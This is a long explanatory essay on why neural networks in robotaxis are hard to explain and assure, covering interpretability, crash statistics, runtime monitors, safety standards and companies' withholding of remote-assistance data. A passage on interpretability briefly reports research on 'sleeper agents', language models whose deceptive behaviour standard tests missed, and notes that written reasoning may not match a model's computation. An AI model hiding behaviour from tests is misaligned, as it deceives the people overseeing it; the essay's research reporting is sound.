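Engineers cannot list in advance how a neural network can fail. They can do this for a brake pump, which can leak, jam or lose pressure, because they understand how a pump works. For a network, they can list only the failures they have already seen or thought to look for. They also cannot test every pattern a network can represent, because there are too many. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* gives a formula for the number of patterns, which comes to about 167 million for 1,000 features when at most three are present at a time. A street at night probably contains more than three things worth representing, which would make the number larger.

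A company that cannot list the failures cannot easily design around them. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* makes this point about weapons that select their own targets, whose users may be unable to set sensible limits on a deployment because they don't know which mistakes are possible. A robotaxi company can keep its cars off the road in snow, since everyone expects snow to cause trouble, but it cannot exclude whatever made the cyclist look like a shadow, because it doesn't know what that was.

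Hand-written software fails in unexpected ways too. MIRI quotes the computer scientist John Fox, who warned in 1993 that formal design techniques are only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate conditions and hazards. But once an engineer finds the faulty line, she can usually work out which other situations would trigger the fault, which she cannot do when a neural network fails to detect a cyclist.

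Engineers also have difficulty checking that a network meets a requirement. Suppose the company requires its cars to detect an unlit cyclist at 40 metres. In ordinary software, an engineer can find the code meant to satisfy a requirement, review it, and test it separately. In a network, the weights that help to detect cyclists also help to detect prams, dogs and lamp posts. In a passage that MIRI quotes, the safety researcher Zeshan Kurd described a network's behaviour as "scattered across its weights and links". The company can measure whether the whole network meets the requirement in its tests, but it can't identify a part responsible for detecting cyclists and check that it is complete.

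This sharing of weights also makes repairs risky. When a network misses a cyclist, engineers usually collect more images of cyclists and retrain it, which can change every weight, including those it uses for school buses. Elhage and colleagues saw a simple version of this when they trained toy networks on five equally important features and varied how often one of them occurred. When that feature occurred more often, the arrows for the other four moved away from its arrow. When it occurred about 40 percent as often as the others, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite arrows, and the rare feature disappeared from the network.

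The experiment shows that a change in how often one thing appears in the data can alter how a network stores everything else, and that the change can be abrupt. The researchers trained these networks separately, so it doesn't show one network forgetting something during an update. A company that adds a million images of school buses makes cyclists a smaller share of its data, whether or not it meant to. It should rerun all of its old tests after every update, but those tests cover only the failures it knows about. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* notes that developers who retrain a system every few weeks or months may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it.

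Finally, an accident investigator may fail to find a cause. If the car stored the images, an engineer can still feed them to the network again and change them a little at a time. She might discover that the network detects the cyclist if she makes his jacket slightly brighter. But it might also detect him if she removes a lamp post or shifts the whole picture a few pixels to the left, and she cannot tell from the network which of these changes points to the real fault. An investigator wants a cause that someone can correct and that explains other accidents too. A slightly dark jacket is hardly such a cause, because the network detects many other cyclists who wear dark jackets.

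### The conflict with conventional safety engineering

Engineers who build aircraft controls or medical devices usually follow a fixed sequence. They identify hazards, estimate the risks, write requirements that reduce them, build parts to meet the requirements, and verify each part against its requirement before testing the whole system. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the bodies that advise the United States government on science, examines where learned components break this sequence.

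In a traditional design, each component has a functional specification, a document that sets out what the component must do. For a learned component, the National Academies explain, the training examples are the specification. This specification is always incomplete because a company cannot supply every possible input. Safety then depends on the assumption that an input between two training examples will get an answer between theirs, but some learning methods do not reliably behave this way.

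Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program written by hand meets its specification. Similar methods exist for neural networks, but they cover only narrow questions, such as whether very small changes to an image's pixels can alter the result, and the National Academies report that these methods do not scale to large networks. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing, which has its own statistical problems.

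Many safety standards also require manufacturers to control changes to a system and to retest and recertify it when it changes. The National Academies expect that these rules will need to be expanded for learned components, to cover models that are updated regularly. Certification works best when an engineer can show that changing one part does not affect the others. If the braking software is a separate module, she can change it, repeat the braking tests and skip the headlamp tests. After a neural network is retrained, she has no comparable grounds for skipping any test.

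Engineers could instead surround a weak component with stronger ones, as they do with unreliable hardware. One such component is a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. But developers usually build these detectors from neural networks too, which tend to learn only the aspects of an image that their training task required. If a new kind of vehicle differs from familiar ones in a way that never varied in the training images, the detector may miss the difference. The National Academies add that developers cannot check before deployment whether the novelties used in testing resemble those the system will meet. They conclude that current learned components "fall short of safety-critical standards", mainly because statistical learning neglects rare events.

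Kroll's comparison with aircraft looks weaker because a trained network is hard to divide into parts that have their own specifications and fail in known ways. Aircraft makers can give strong guarantees largely because engineers divide an aircraft this way.

### When the driving rules are learned too

In a self-driving car with separate modules, engineers can narrow a failure down to one part of the system. The National Academies reproduce a typical design with eight separate vision components. If such a car hits a cyclist, an engineer can check the list of objects that perception passed on. If the cyclist is missing from the list, the fault lies in perception, though she may never learn why the network missed him. If he is on the list, she should look at prediction or planning.

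Since about 2024, some developers have moved towards end-to-end systems, in which one network, or several trained together, turns camera images into driving commands. The intermediate list may then no longer exist in readable form. Hand-written planning rules also disappear or shrink to a few checks around the network.

Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking was a written rule, which investigators could find and question. An end-to-end system might also wait a second before braking hard, perhaps because the human drivers in its training data often did, but no line of code would specify the delay. The engineers might not know about the delay until they measured it, and they could not delete it. They would have to train the network on different examples, or penalise the delay during training, and then check what else had changed.

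Moving from written rules to learned behaviour therefore changes the kind of opacity as well as the amount. When the delay was a written rule, it was only socially opaque, and a regulator with a right to see the code could have ended that opacity. Once the same behaviour is learned, the reason for it may be unknown to everyone, and a regulator would learn much less from seeing the code. Similarly, if a regulator asks how a car decides to pass a stopped bus, a company that could once have answered with a rule, even if the rule was bad, can now offer videos of what the car did at other buses.

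A readable rule can still be dangerous, though, as Uber's was, and an end-to-end system may well drive more safely than the modular one it replaces. Developers can also keep some boundaries by training the network to produce a list of objects alongside its steering commands, or by letting a simple written program overrule it when radar detects something solid ahead. However, the list is useful to an investigator only if the network's driving depends on it, which is itself a question about the inside of the network. Some decisions remain as open to question as before, such as whose driving the company chose to copy.

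### What interpretability research can find

Interpretability is research into what trained models compute and why. If it succeeded completely, technical opacity would disappear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys the field's most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe a network's internal workings in terms people understand.

Researchers have made progress. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus showed that the early layers of an image network detect edges, while deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. More recent work addresses superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-describes the outputs of many neurons as a combination of a few entries from a long list. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one feature. Applied to the triangle of A, B and C, a sparse autoencoder would ideally produce a list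 with three entries and show which were present. By mid-2024 researchers had used sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters.

The lists have many flaws, and Barez and colleagues devote part of their survey to the method's failures. Some entries never become active, and others duplicate each other. One feature can split into several entries, or a general feature can fail to activate in some cases because a more specific one activates instead. The features can also change when researchers repeat the procedure from a different random starting point. This is a particular problem for safety engineers, who want to report what is in the network rather than what one run of the tool happened to find.

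Circuit tracing tries to follow the route from features in the input, through intermediate features, to the output. Researchers often do this in a replacement model, a more readable model trained to imitate the original. For the largest models, such detailed analysis can take more computing power than is practical. Some tools need less computing power, notably probes, which are small classifiers that test whether the network contains a particular piece of information, but these tools often give only a coarse picture.

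A replacement model may not work the same way as the original, because two networks can produce the same outputs by different internal methods. A circuit found in the replacement may therefore not exist in the original. Barez and colleagues point out that if researchers search a replacement for signs of deception and find none, they can conclude only that they found none in the replacement. When several explanations fit the original network equally well, it is also unclear whether one of them must be the true one or all are acceptable.

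Simpler tools have similar limits. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output, so it might highlight the cyclist's legs. Hatherley and colleagues report computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that such a map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. They also cite a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained networks. They themselves think an imperfect explanation can still help people predict how a model's output will change, which is different from showing what happens inside the model.

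Researchers are also trying to get explanations of language models in words. Some fine-tune a language model to answer questions about a network's internal state, which is convenient but gives them another trained model to check. Many language models write out steps of reasoning before they answer, and engineers can read that text for signs of trouble, though it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

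The strongest evidence that looking inside can help comes from work on language models with hidden behaviour. In 2024 researchers led by Evan Hubinger studied "sleeper agents", models with deceptive behaviour that standard tests failed to reveal. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues then detected this behaviour from the models' internal activity. But researchers had put the behaviour there deliberately, so they knew there was something to find. An engineer with a newly trained driving network doesn't know whether it has hidden behaviour or what to look for.

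These methods may also transfer poorly to cars, because researchers have developed and tested most of them on transformer-based language models. According to the survey, large-scale studies of features and circuits in modern convolutional networks, a common design for vision, remain limited. Monitoring methods can degrade on inputs unlike those researchers used to develop them, and a robotaxi company would most want to know what its network was doing when inputs were unfamiliar.

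All of this makes interpretability better at finding faults than at ruling them out. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. If an engineer found that her cyclist detector relied on street lamps, she could collect images from unlit roads and keep the cars off such roads in the meantime, even if she understood little else about the network. If she looked for such a fault and found none, she would have only weak evidence that the network was free of them.

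Barez and colleagues call the idea that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested", and advise developers to combine interpretability with other safeguards. They also think developers should generally be free to release AI services without completely understanding them if they meet well-defined practical thresholds, except in special cases such as high-stakes domains. A robotaxi is presumably such a case, but no current method could give its makers the complete understanding that the exception seems to require.

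## How to judge a component nobody can explain

An engineer who cannot interpret a neural network can still measure how safely it drives. If a fleet of robotaxis covers enough miles with few enough crashes, that record is a reason to expect the next mile to be safe. Rarer outcomes take more miles to measure, and deaths are very rare even among human drivers.

### How many miles without a death?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, starts with the safety record of human drivers. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Suppose a company wants to show that its cars are no deadlier than that.

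Call the rate R, in deaths per mile. If the chance of a death in any one mile is R, the chance of completing that mile without one is 1 − R, and the chance of completing n miles without one is (1 − R)ⁿ. This shrinks as n grows, so a long run without a death becomes hard to put down to luck. For 95 per cent confidence (C = 0.95), the company needs a run so long that cars with a death rate of R would manage it only 5 per cent of the time:

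(1 − R)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − R) is almost exactly −R when R is tiny, gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / R

For 95 per cent confidence, the numerator is very nearly 3. Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles.

If one death occurred along the way, the company would need about 435 million miles with no second death, by the same method. Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because there are fewer failures to count. Injury rates are easier to test because people report about 70 injuries for every death, so roughly 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

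In 2016 these distances looked out of reach, because 100 test cars driving day and night would have needed 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. Waymo now reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to June 2026. The similarity is not meaningful, because the formula requires miles without a single death, and Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category. It says it hasn't driven far enough to judge them. Waymo also drove most of those miles after opening the service to the public, so they could not have informed the decision to open it.

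The formula also assumes that miles are independent of one another, that the software stays the same, and that the cars will later meet similar conditions. Independence is doubtful because every car in a fleet can share the same fault. Human drivers each judge an unlit junction for themselves, but a hundred robotaxis may all make the same mistake there, much as Waymo's cars passed one school bus after another in Austin. If the fault appears only in rare conditions, such as the first icy night of winter, it may not show up in the record until many cars meet those conditions at once.

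### Waymo's record so far

There is now a lot of evidence on outcomes more common than death. Waymo's researchers have published peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since extended the analysis to all 271.3 million miles. The table compares the number of injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, regardless of fault, with the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance.

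| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Across all crash types, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The second figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

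An independent check appeared in July 2026 as a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver. Companies had to report scrapes that ordinary motorists would not, so the researchers read each crash description and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, or 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 60 to 75 per cent fewer, so luck is a very poor explanation for the difference.

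The IIHS researchers also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure, but they used a very different human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The IIHS used police-reported crashes across the whole urban area. Waymo's cars do better than either benchmark, so they do seem to have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the size of the advantage depends a good deal on the benchmark.

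Injuries fell partly because almost half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo answers that crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82 per cent, and airbags in its cars go off whether or not anyone is inside.

The rates of rarer crashes are still uncertain. The IIHS researchers counted 3 crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but the interval runs from 62 per cent lower to 3.7 times as high. Waymo's later figures, from more than five times the miles, are much better and probably show that its cars have a lower rate of crashes with cyclists than human drivers, but that result so far comes only from the company's own analysis. Waymo also reports a 100 per cent reduction in crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes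 over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15 per cent of the time.

The IIHS sample contains no deaths. Human drivers would have been in roughly one fatal crash over the same distance, so an equally deadly fleet would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

Nobody yet knows how these cars compare with human drivers around cyclists after dark. Of the Waymo crashes that the IIHS researchers kept in their analysis, 41 per cent happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. But the researchers had no figures for the miles that either group drove in the dark, so the difference may only mean that robotaxis do more of their driving at night. Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not caused a crash, such as illegally passing a school bus.

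### Updates and new cities

All these figures are averages over cars that ran many versions of the software. Jang (2026) calls each release "a discontinuous change in the insured risk" in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a paper on how insurers should price robotaxi liability. An update can change a fleet's driving overnight, much faster than human drivers change as a population.

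Technical opacity makes this worse because engineers who retrain a network cannot say which of the old miles still apply, just as they have no grounds for skipping any test. Counting none of the old miles would be very strict. Waymo's cars drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026, so a version that stayed in service for one month would drive about 15 million. A month without a death would then rule out only rates above about 20 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about 18 times the rate for human drivers.

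Waymo combines the miles from all its releases instead. It argues that recent miles make up most of the total, and that dividing the miles would leave each part too small to analyse. It also points out that researchers treated earlier safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking, the same way. This is reasonable if most updates make the cars safer or leave them about as safe as before, but a bad release could go unnoticed in the average for some time.

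When a record is thin, insurers typically use a method called credibility weighting. To estimate the crash rate in one city, an insurer multiplies that city's own rate by a weight Z, multiplies the average rate over all cities by 1 − Z, and adds the two. In the usual formula, Z = w/(w + K), where w is the number of miles driven in the city. K is large when individual records are noisy or when cities differ little, and a larger K moves the estimate towards the average. Jang applied a more elaborate version to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities, over about 116 million miles. The weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so even in cities where Waymo had years of experience, the city's own record received less than half the weight.

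In a new city w is zero, so the whole estimate comes from data collected elsewhere. Its accuracy depends on whether the new streets resemble the old ones. Jang's example is that software trained mostly in Phoenix may do worse in San Francisco's denser grid. Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of its September comparison because its cars had driven too few miles there, although they were already driving with no one at the wheel. The current comparison excludes freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow, so the 271 million miles include almost nothing that would help a regulator in Boston judge how the cars would handle their first winter there.

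### Simulation

Developers can test a new release in simulated traffic before it goes on the road. They can repeat a situation thousands of times, varying the speed of a cyclist or the angle of the sun, without endangering anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

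A library of human crashes is good for testing whether software avoids human mistakes, but less useful for finding mistakes that only the software would make. A pass rate on selected cases also doesn't provide a crash rate per mile. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator meant to estimate that rate by generating continuous, realistic traffic. In about 6,000 simulated episodes, the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, had about 4 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate the paper gives for the average human driver.

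They also gave the planner a perfect list of the objects around it. Their test therefore revealed a lot about planning but nothing about perception, and could not have shown whether the vision network would mistake a cyclist for a shadow. Developers can simulate camera images too, but they need evidence that the network handles artificial images as it handles real ones. They can't get that evidence from the weights, so they have to compare simulation results with those on the road, which again requires many miles of driving.

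### A simple monitor around the network

Engineers can also avoid relying on the network alone. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies methods from aircraft and railway control, where designers may have to show less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot support a claim like that, so engineers normally add a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for learned components. They propose surrounding these components with simpler systems, called guards or runtime monitors, that detect failures and intervene.

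A monitor for a robotaxi might only compare the distance to the nearest solid object ahead with the distance the car needs to stop. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes take effect and a deceleration a, needs a distance of vt + v²/(2a). At 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, that is about 22 metres. If the lidar detects something solid closer than that in the car's path, the monitor brakes, whatever the network proposes. The program would be a few lines long, and an engineer could prove that it meets its specification.

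But the proof covers only what the program does with its measurements. The monitor also has to detect objects, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that monitors for cars often depend on machine learning to perceive their surroundings. A monitor that braked for every lidar return would stop for steam and drifting plastic bags. If engineers tune it to ignore weak returns, it may miss a cyclist. Uber added its one-second delay for the same reason, to avoid false alarms. Some rules also can't be expressed as simple physical measurements. To stop for a school bus, a car has to recognise the bus and its flashing lights.

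Engineers can reduce how much they need to trust perception by using two channels that work differently, such as cameras and lidar. If each misses one cyclist in a thousand and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same cyclist only once in a million. Heavy rain can make both fail at once, though, so the true figure is likely to be worse, and engineers again have to measure it. They can also divide the operating domain into small sets of conditions, which Bloomfield and Rushby call micro-ODDs, and assure perception for one set at a time. A monitor gives strong protection against the failures that its designers could define, even if nobody knows why the network caused them.

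### Guidance for assuring machine learning

Developers need to combine miles, simulations and monitors into a single argument, and several bodies have published guidance on how to do it. Researchers at the University of York wrote AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which takes developers from safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. For a cyclist detector, the developers would have to state how reliably it must detect an unlit cyclist and at what distance, and justify that requirement from the hazards of the whole car. They would also have to argue that their data include enough unlit cyclists, and test the network on images the training team never used. Following AMLAS produces a safety argument for the learned component, with evidence attached to each step.

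AMLAS exposes gaps that a single accuracy figure would not reveal, such as a requirement for night driving when the data contains no night images. It cannot show that the developers thought of every condition the data should have covered. For example, testing on separate patients would not have exposed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data.

UL 4600, a standard that the American organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the whole autonomous product, including maintenance and the company's safety culture. Developers must produce a safety case and keep checking its assumptions once the cars are in service. The standard lists many things to consider, but it doesn't prescribe a design or set an acceptable crash rate, so a company can follow it and still accept more risk than the public would. The protection it gives depends heavily on who reviews the safety case and how sceptical they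 are.

ISO/PAS 8800, published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It adds to ISO 26262, an older standard mainly concerned with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A network that misses a cyclist may not be malfunctioning in that sense, since it does exactly what its weights determine. ISO/PAS 8800 asks developers to treat such shortcomings as a source of risk throughout the system's life, from the choice of data to monitoring in use. As with the other two documents, compliance shows that a developer has worked methodically, but not why the network gives the answers it does.

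The National Academies find that governments have made progress on AI guidance, but that guidance alone cannot meet the stringent requirements of safety-critical systems. They call for new standards and test methods, and want manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, rather than rely on investigations after accidents. A brand-new service has driven too few miles to show this from its mileage record, so the quality of the other evidence matters more.

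### Is a good record enough?

Some people think no amount of such evidence can justify using an unexplained system where lives are at stake. Hatherley and colleagues, writing about medicine, cite experts who recommended in 2017 that institutions ban black boxes from high-stakes decisions. As they describe the reasoning behind such views, a doctor who cannot see how the software reached a diagnosis may have no justification for accepting it, and if she disagrees, she has no rational way to decide which of them is right.

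Others argue instead that reliability is itself a justification. Hatherley and colleagues accept that information about a system's reliability can sometimes help a doctor justify following or overriding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because it helped patients. Regulators also license taxi drivers without being able to inspect how their brains make decisions. On this view, if robotaxis injure far fewer people than human drivers do, a regulator who takes them off the road until someone explains their weights is choosing more injuries in exchange for an explanation that would not help the injured.

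The comparison with aspirin holds only in part. Aspirin's molecule stays the same, while a software release can change an AI component. Doctors can also see how each patient responds to aspirin and stop the treatment. Hatherley and colleagues mention radiologists who identified lung lesions more accurately when saliency maps accompanied the software's results, partly because they got better at overruling its errors. A robotaxi passenger can't overrule the software in the second before a crash, so even a decent explanation of each output would do little for her. It could instead help engineers judge whether the component's record will hold in new conditions.

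Much of the disagreement is about how closely future conditions will resemble those in which the record was collected. The pneumonia network's record would have stopped being a guide to its performance once hospitals used the network to decide on treatment. Robotaxis' records are a much better guide to how they will drive on the same streets next month. The evidence on injuries in cities like Phoenix seems strong enough to justify continuing the service there without an explanation of the network. It doesn't justify a claim about deaths, or by itself a winter service in Boston, because those conclusions rely on similarities that nobody has checked.

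Being better than human drivers may also be too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues note that the human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it doesn't make a system "safe". An average can also improve while one group does worse. If a new release reduced collisions between cars but increased collisions with cyclists, total injuries could still fall, and cyclists would have good reason to object.

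### What outsiders need in order to check

All this evidence depends on what companies disclose, a weakness that no statistical method can repair. Companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage. The IIHS researchers found 41 driverless Cruise crashes and 64 driverless Waymo crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, but could not tell which fleet crashed more often per mile. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the types of crash each group has, so it cannot show how often any group crashes. Even Waymo's crash rates rely on mileage and crash reports from Waymo, and companies had partly blacked out nearly all the descriptions that the IIHS researchers used. Axios' *Autonomous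 vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo supports fuller reporting requirements.

Mileage alone would not be enough to judge the cars. An outsider needs the miles and failures for each software version to tell whether last month's release made the cars worse. To judge how safe they are around cyclists after dark, she needs the miles by time of day and the near misses as well as the crashes. To judge how they might perform in a new city, she needs to know the conditions in which the old miles were driven. She can buy a company's brake pump and test it in a workshop. With a copy of the network and the right skills, she could test that too, but she would still lack the record of what it did on the road. Because the network is technically opaque, everyone depends on that record to judge it, and the company decides how much of it anyone else sees.

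## What the public cannot learn about a deployment

Crash statistics show how a fleet performed under decisions its owner had already made. A cyclist can't judge whether those decisions were sensible without knowing what they were, and she can't find out most of what matters to her. The company has the answers in its manuals, approval documents and staff rotas, or could work them out from its logs.

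### Seven decisions an outsider would need to see

Most claims about a system's safety depend on its operating domain, the conditions it was designed for. A car may have a good safety record on the roads its developers had in mind and a poor one elsewhere. Yet an American company that reports a crash may black out whether the car was inside its operating domain at the time, a problem Consumer Reports (2026) raised with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Without this information, someone reading the public report can't tell whether the company may need better software for the roads the car was meant for or a stricter limit to stop it from driving itself elsewhere.

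Alarm and braking thresholds determine how certain the software must be of a hazard before it brakes hard, so someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one cyclist. Drivers see only the results. A Tesla owner interviewed for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* said her car had suddenly braked at 75 miles per hour on a freeway with traffic close behind. She suspected the shadow of an overpass was the cause. Tesla also lets owners choose between driving profiles with names such as "Chill" and "Mad Max", but owners had to learn what each one does by trial and error.

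Release criteria are the results a system must achieve before the company puts it on the road or removes a safeguard. In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the company's robotaxis in Austin were driving with no safety monitor in the car. According to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, the news site Electrek reported that Tesla seemed to have put employees in a second car that followed each robotaxi for the whole trip. An outsider would want to know what test result persuaded Tesla to remove the monitor, and what result would let it stop using the second car. Without these criteria, it is hard to tell whether Tesla removed the monitor because the robotaxis had become safe enough or because it wanted publicity.

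Staffing matters most when many cars need help at once. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo told the Senate it has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars or so. That may be plenty on an ordinary afternoon but far too few when traffic lights fail across a city, as they did in San Francisco's power cut of December 2025. An outsider would need to know how long cars waited for an answer in the worst hour, which an average staffing level doesn't show.

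People near a car can sometimes protect themselves from a fault if they know about it. Waymo's cars had trouble with stopped school buses in Austin, and by February 2026, SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) was citing reports of 6 cars passing stopped buses in Atlanta as well. A parent who knew this could tell a child to wait until the robotaxi had stopped. Parents in Austin knew about the problem largely because of the school district's cameras, but few other faults happen in front of a camera the company doesn't own.

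Waymo's cars kept encountering school buses while its engineers worked on the repair, so somebody presumably judged the residual risk tolerable, or at least not bad enough to keep the cars away from bus routes at school hours. Parents could reasonably have disagreed. To argue about it properly, they would have needed the company's estimate of how many more buses its cars would pass, and it isn't clear from outside whether anyone made one.

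Companies have lately faced the most questions about the seventh decision, which is how much a driverless car may rely on remote staff.

### What companies disclosed about remote assistance

In February 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that some of the people who advise its cars work in the Philippines. That same week Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Markey's office published the results in March as *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven refused to say how often their remote staff intervene.

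The companies disclosed a fair amount about other aspects of their remote operations. Waymo's overseas agents make up half of its remote workforce, and they need a driving licence from their own country rather than an American one. Tesla's remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, whereas nearly all the other companies said their staff only give advice. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, described 12-hour shifts and limits on the use of personal devices in the workspace.

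Several companies also gave figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote worker. Waymo's average is 150 milliseconds one way for staff in the United States and 250 for those overseas. If the remote worker were steering, this delay would matter a great deal, because a car doing 15 metres per second covers almost 4 metres in 250 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research in which 300 milliseconds can be dangerous, but that research concerns remote driving, and the office acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous latency for remote advice. An adviser probably needs a second or more to take in the scene, so for Waymo's staff an extra tenth of a second is likely to matter less than whether they know the American rules about school buses.

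The missing figure is how often cars ask for help, and it matters more than any of these. If a car asks once a month, mistakes by the remote staff are a small part of the total risk. But if it asks several times on every trip, the staff are in effect part of the driving system, and a network failure could strand much of the fleet. The public can't tell from Waymo's staffing figure which case is closer to the truth. If each exchange took ten seconds and the agents never paused, seventy agents could handle about 25,000 requests an hour, or roughly eight for every car in the fleet, but they could also be idle for most of the day.

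Every company assured the senator that its software would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because in January a Waymo car followed a remote operator's wrong answer and passed a stopped school bus. The doubt seems justified, and the problem is general. Software can reject advice that conflicts with something it has detected, such as an instruction to drive into a wall. But it requests help when it can't classify what it has detected, so it often has nothing reliable to check the answer against.

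### How the facts stay hidden

Trade secrecy is the reason companies give most openly. Tesla wrote to Markey that the frequency of interventions would reveal "highly sensitive trade secrets", although the same letter described remote driving as something for "rare cases". Waymo did not want competitors to learn how mature its technology is, according to *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*, published by the Swedish trade publication etn.se. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says only that the frequency "varies" and that the company is confident in its approach. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks companies keep quiet because the numbers would show "how not-capable these systems really are". She hasn't seen the numbers either, but her explanation is close to Waymo's, since both assume the numbers would reveal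 how good the technology is.

Product names can mislead people even when a company withholds no documents. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called "Full Self-Driving" that requires constant human supervision. Stilgoe recounts that Germany's transport minister asked the company in 2016 to rename the earlier Autopilot, and that Tesla responded with a survey in which 98 per cent of German drivers said they were aware of its limits. Even if those drivers understood the limits perfectly, other people also hear the name, including cyclists who share the road with the car but have never owned one or read its manual.

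Some disclosures are too long or too technical to use. When NHTSA reported on the fatal 2016 Tesla crash, its main recommendation was that drivers read all the instructions and warnings in the owner's manual. That is sound advice, but drivers must still work out how pages of warnings apply to the next junction. Raw data can be even harder to use. Only one of the drivers interviewed for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* shared her Tesla's logs with the researchers, which she could do because California's privacy rules entitle residents to their data. She had never looked at the logs until the researchers asked. Even a determined owner would probably need an engineer to explain the entries.

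Responsibility is also spread across several firms. At the time of the 2016 crash, Tesla's cars used a vision system from the Israeli company Mobileye. Mobileye said afterwards that automatic emergency braking systems were not then designed to react to a vehicle crossing from the side. A customer who asked only Tesla might never have heard this from Mobileye, the firm that knew it best. Waymo's new minivan comes from the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr, Waymo installs the driving system in the United States, and a worker in the Philippines may advise the car on the road. Each firm can answer truthfully about its own part while nobody explains how the parts behave together. Because Waymo is the operator, it is at least an obvious firm to ask first.

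Finally, companies may never record a failure in a form that anyone could disclose. California requires developers to report disengagements, the moments when a test car's software gives up or a human takes over. For 2016, Tesla reported on four test cars that had driven 550 miles and disengaged about every three miles. Tesla claimed that its customers had by then driven more than a billion miles on Autopilot, but the report included none of those miles. Stilgoe adds that companies largely decide what counts as a disengagement.

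### What drivers believe about their own cars

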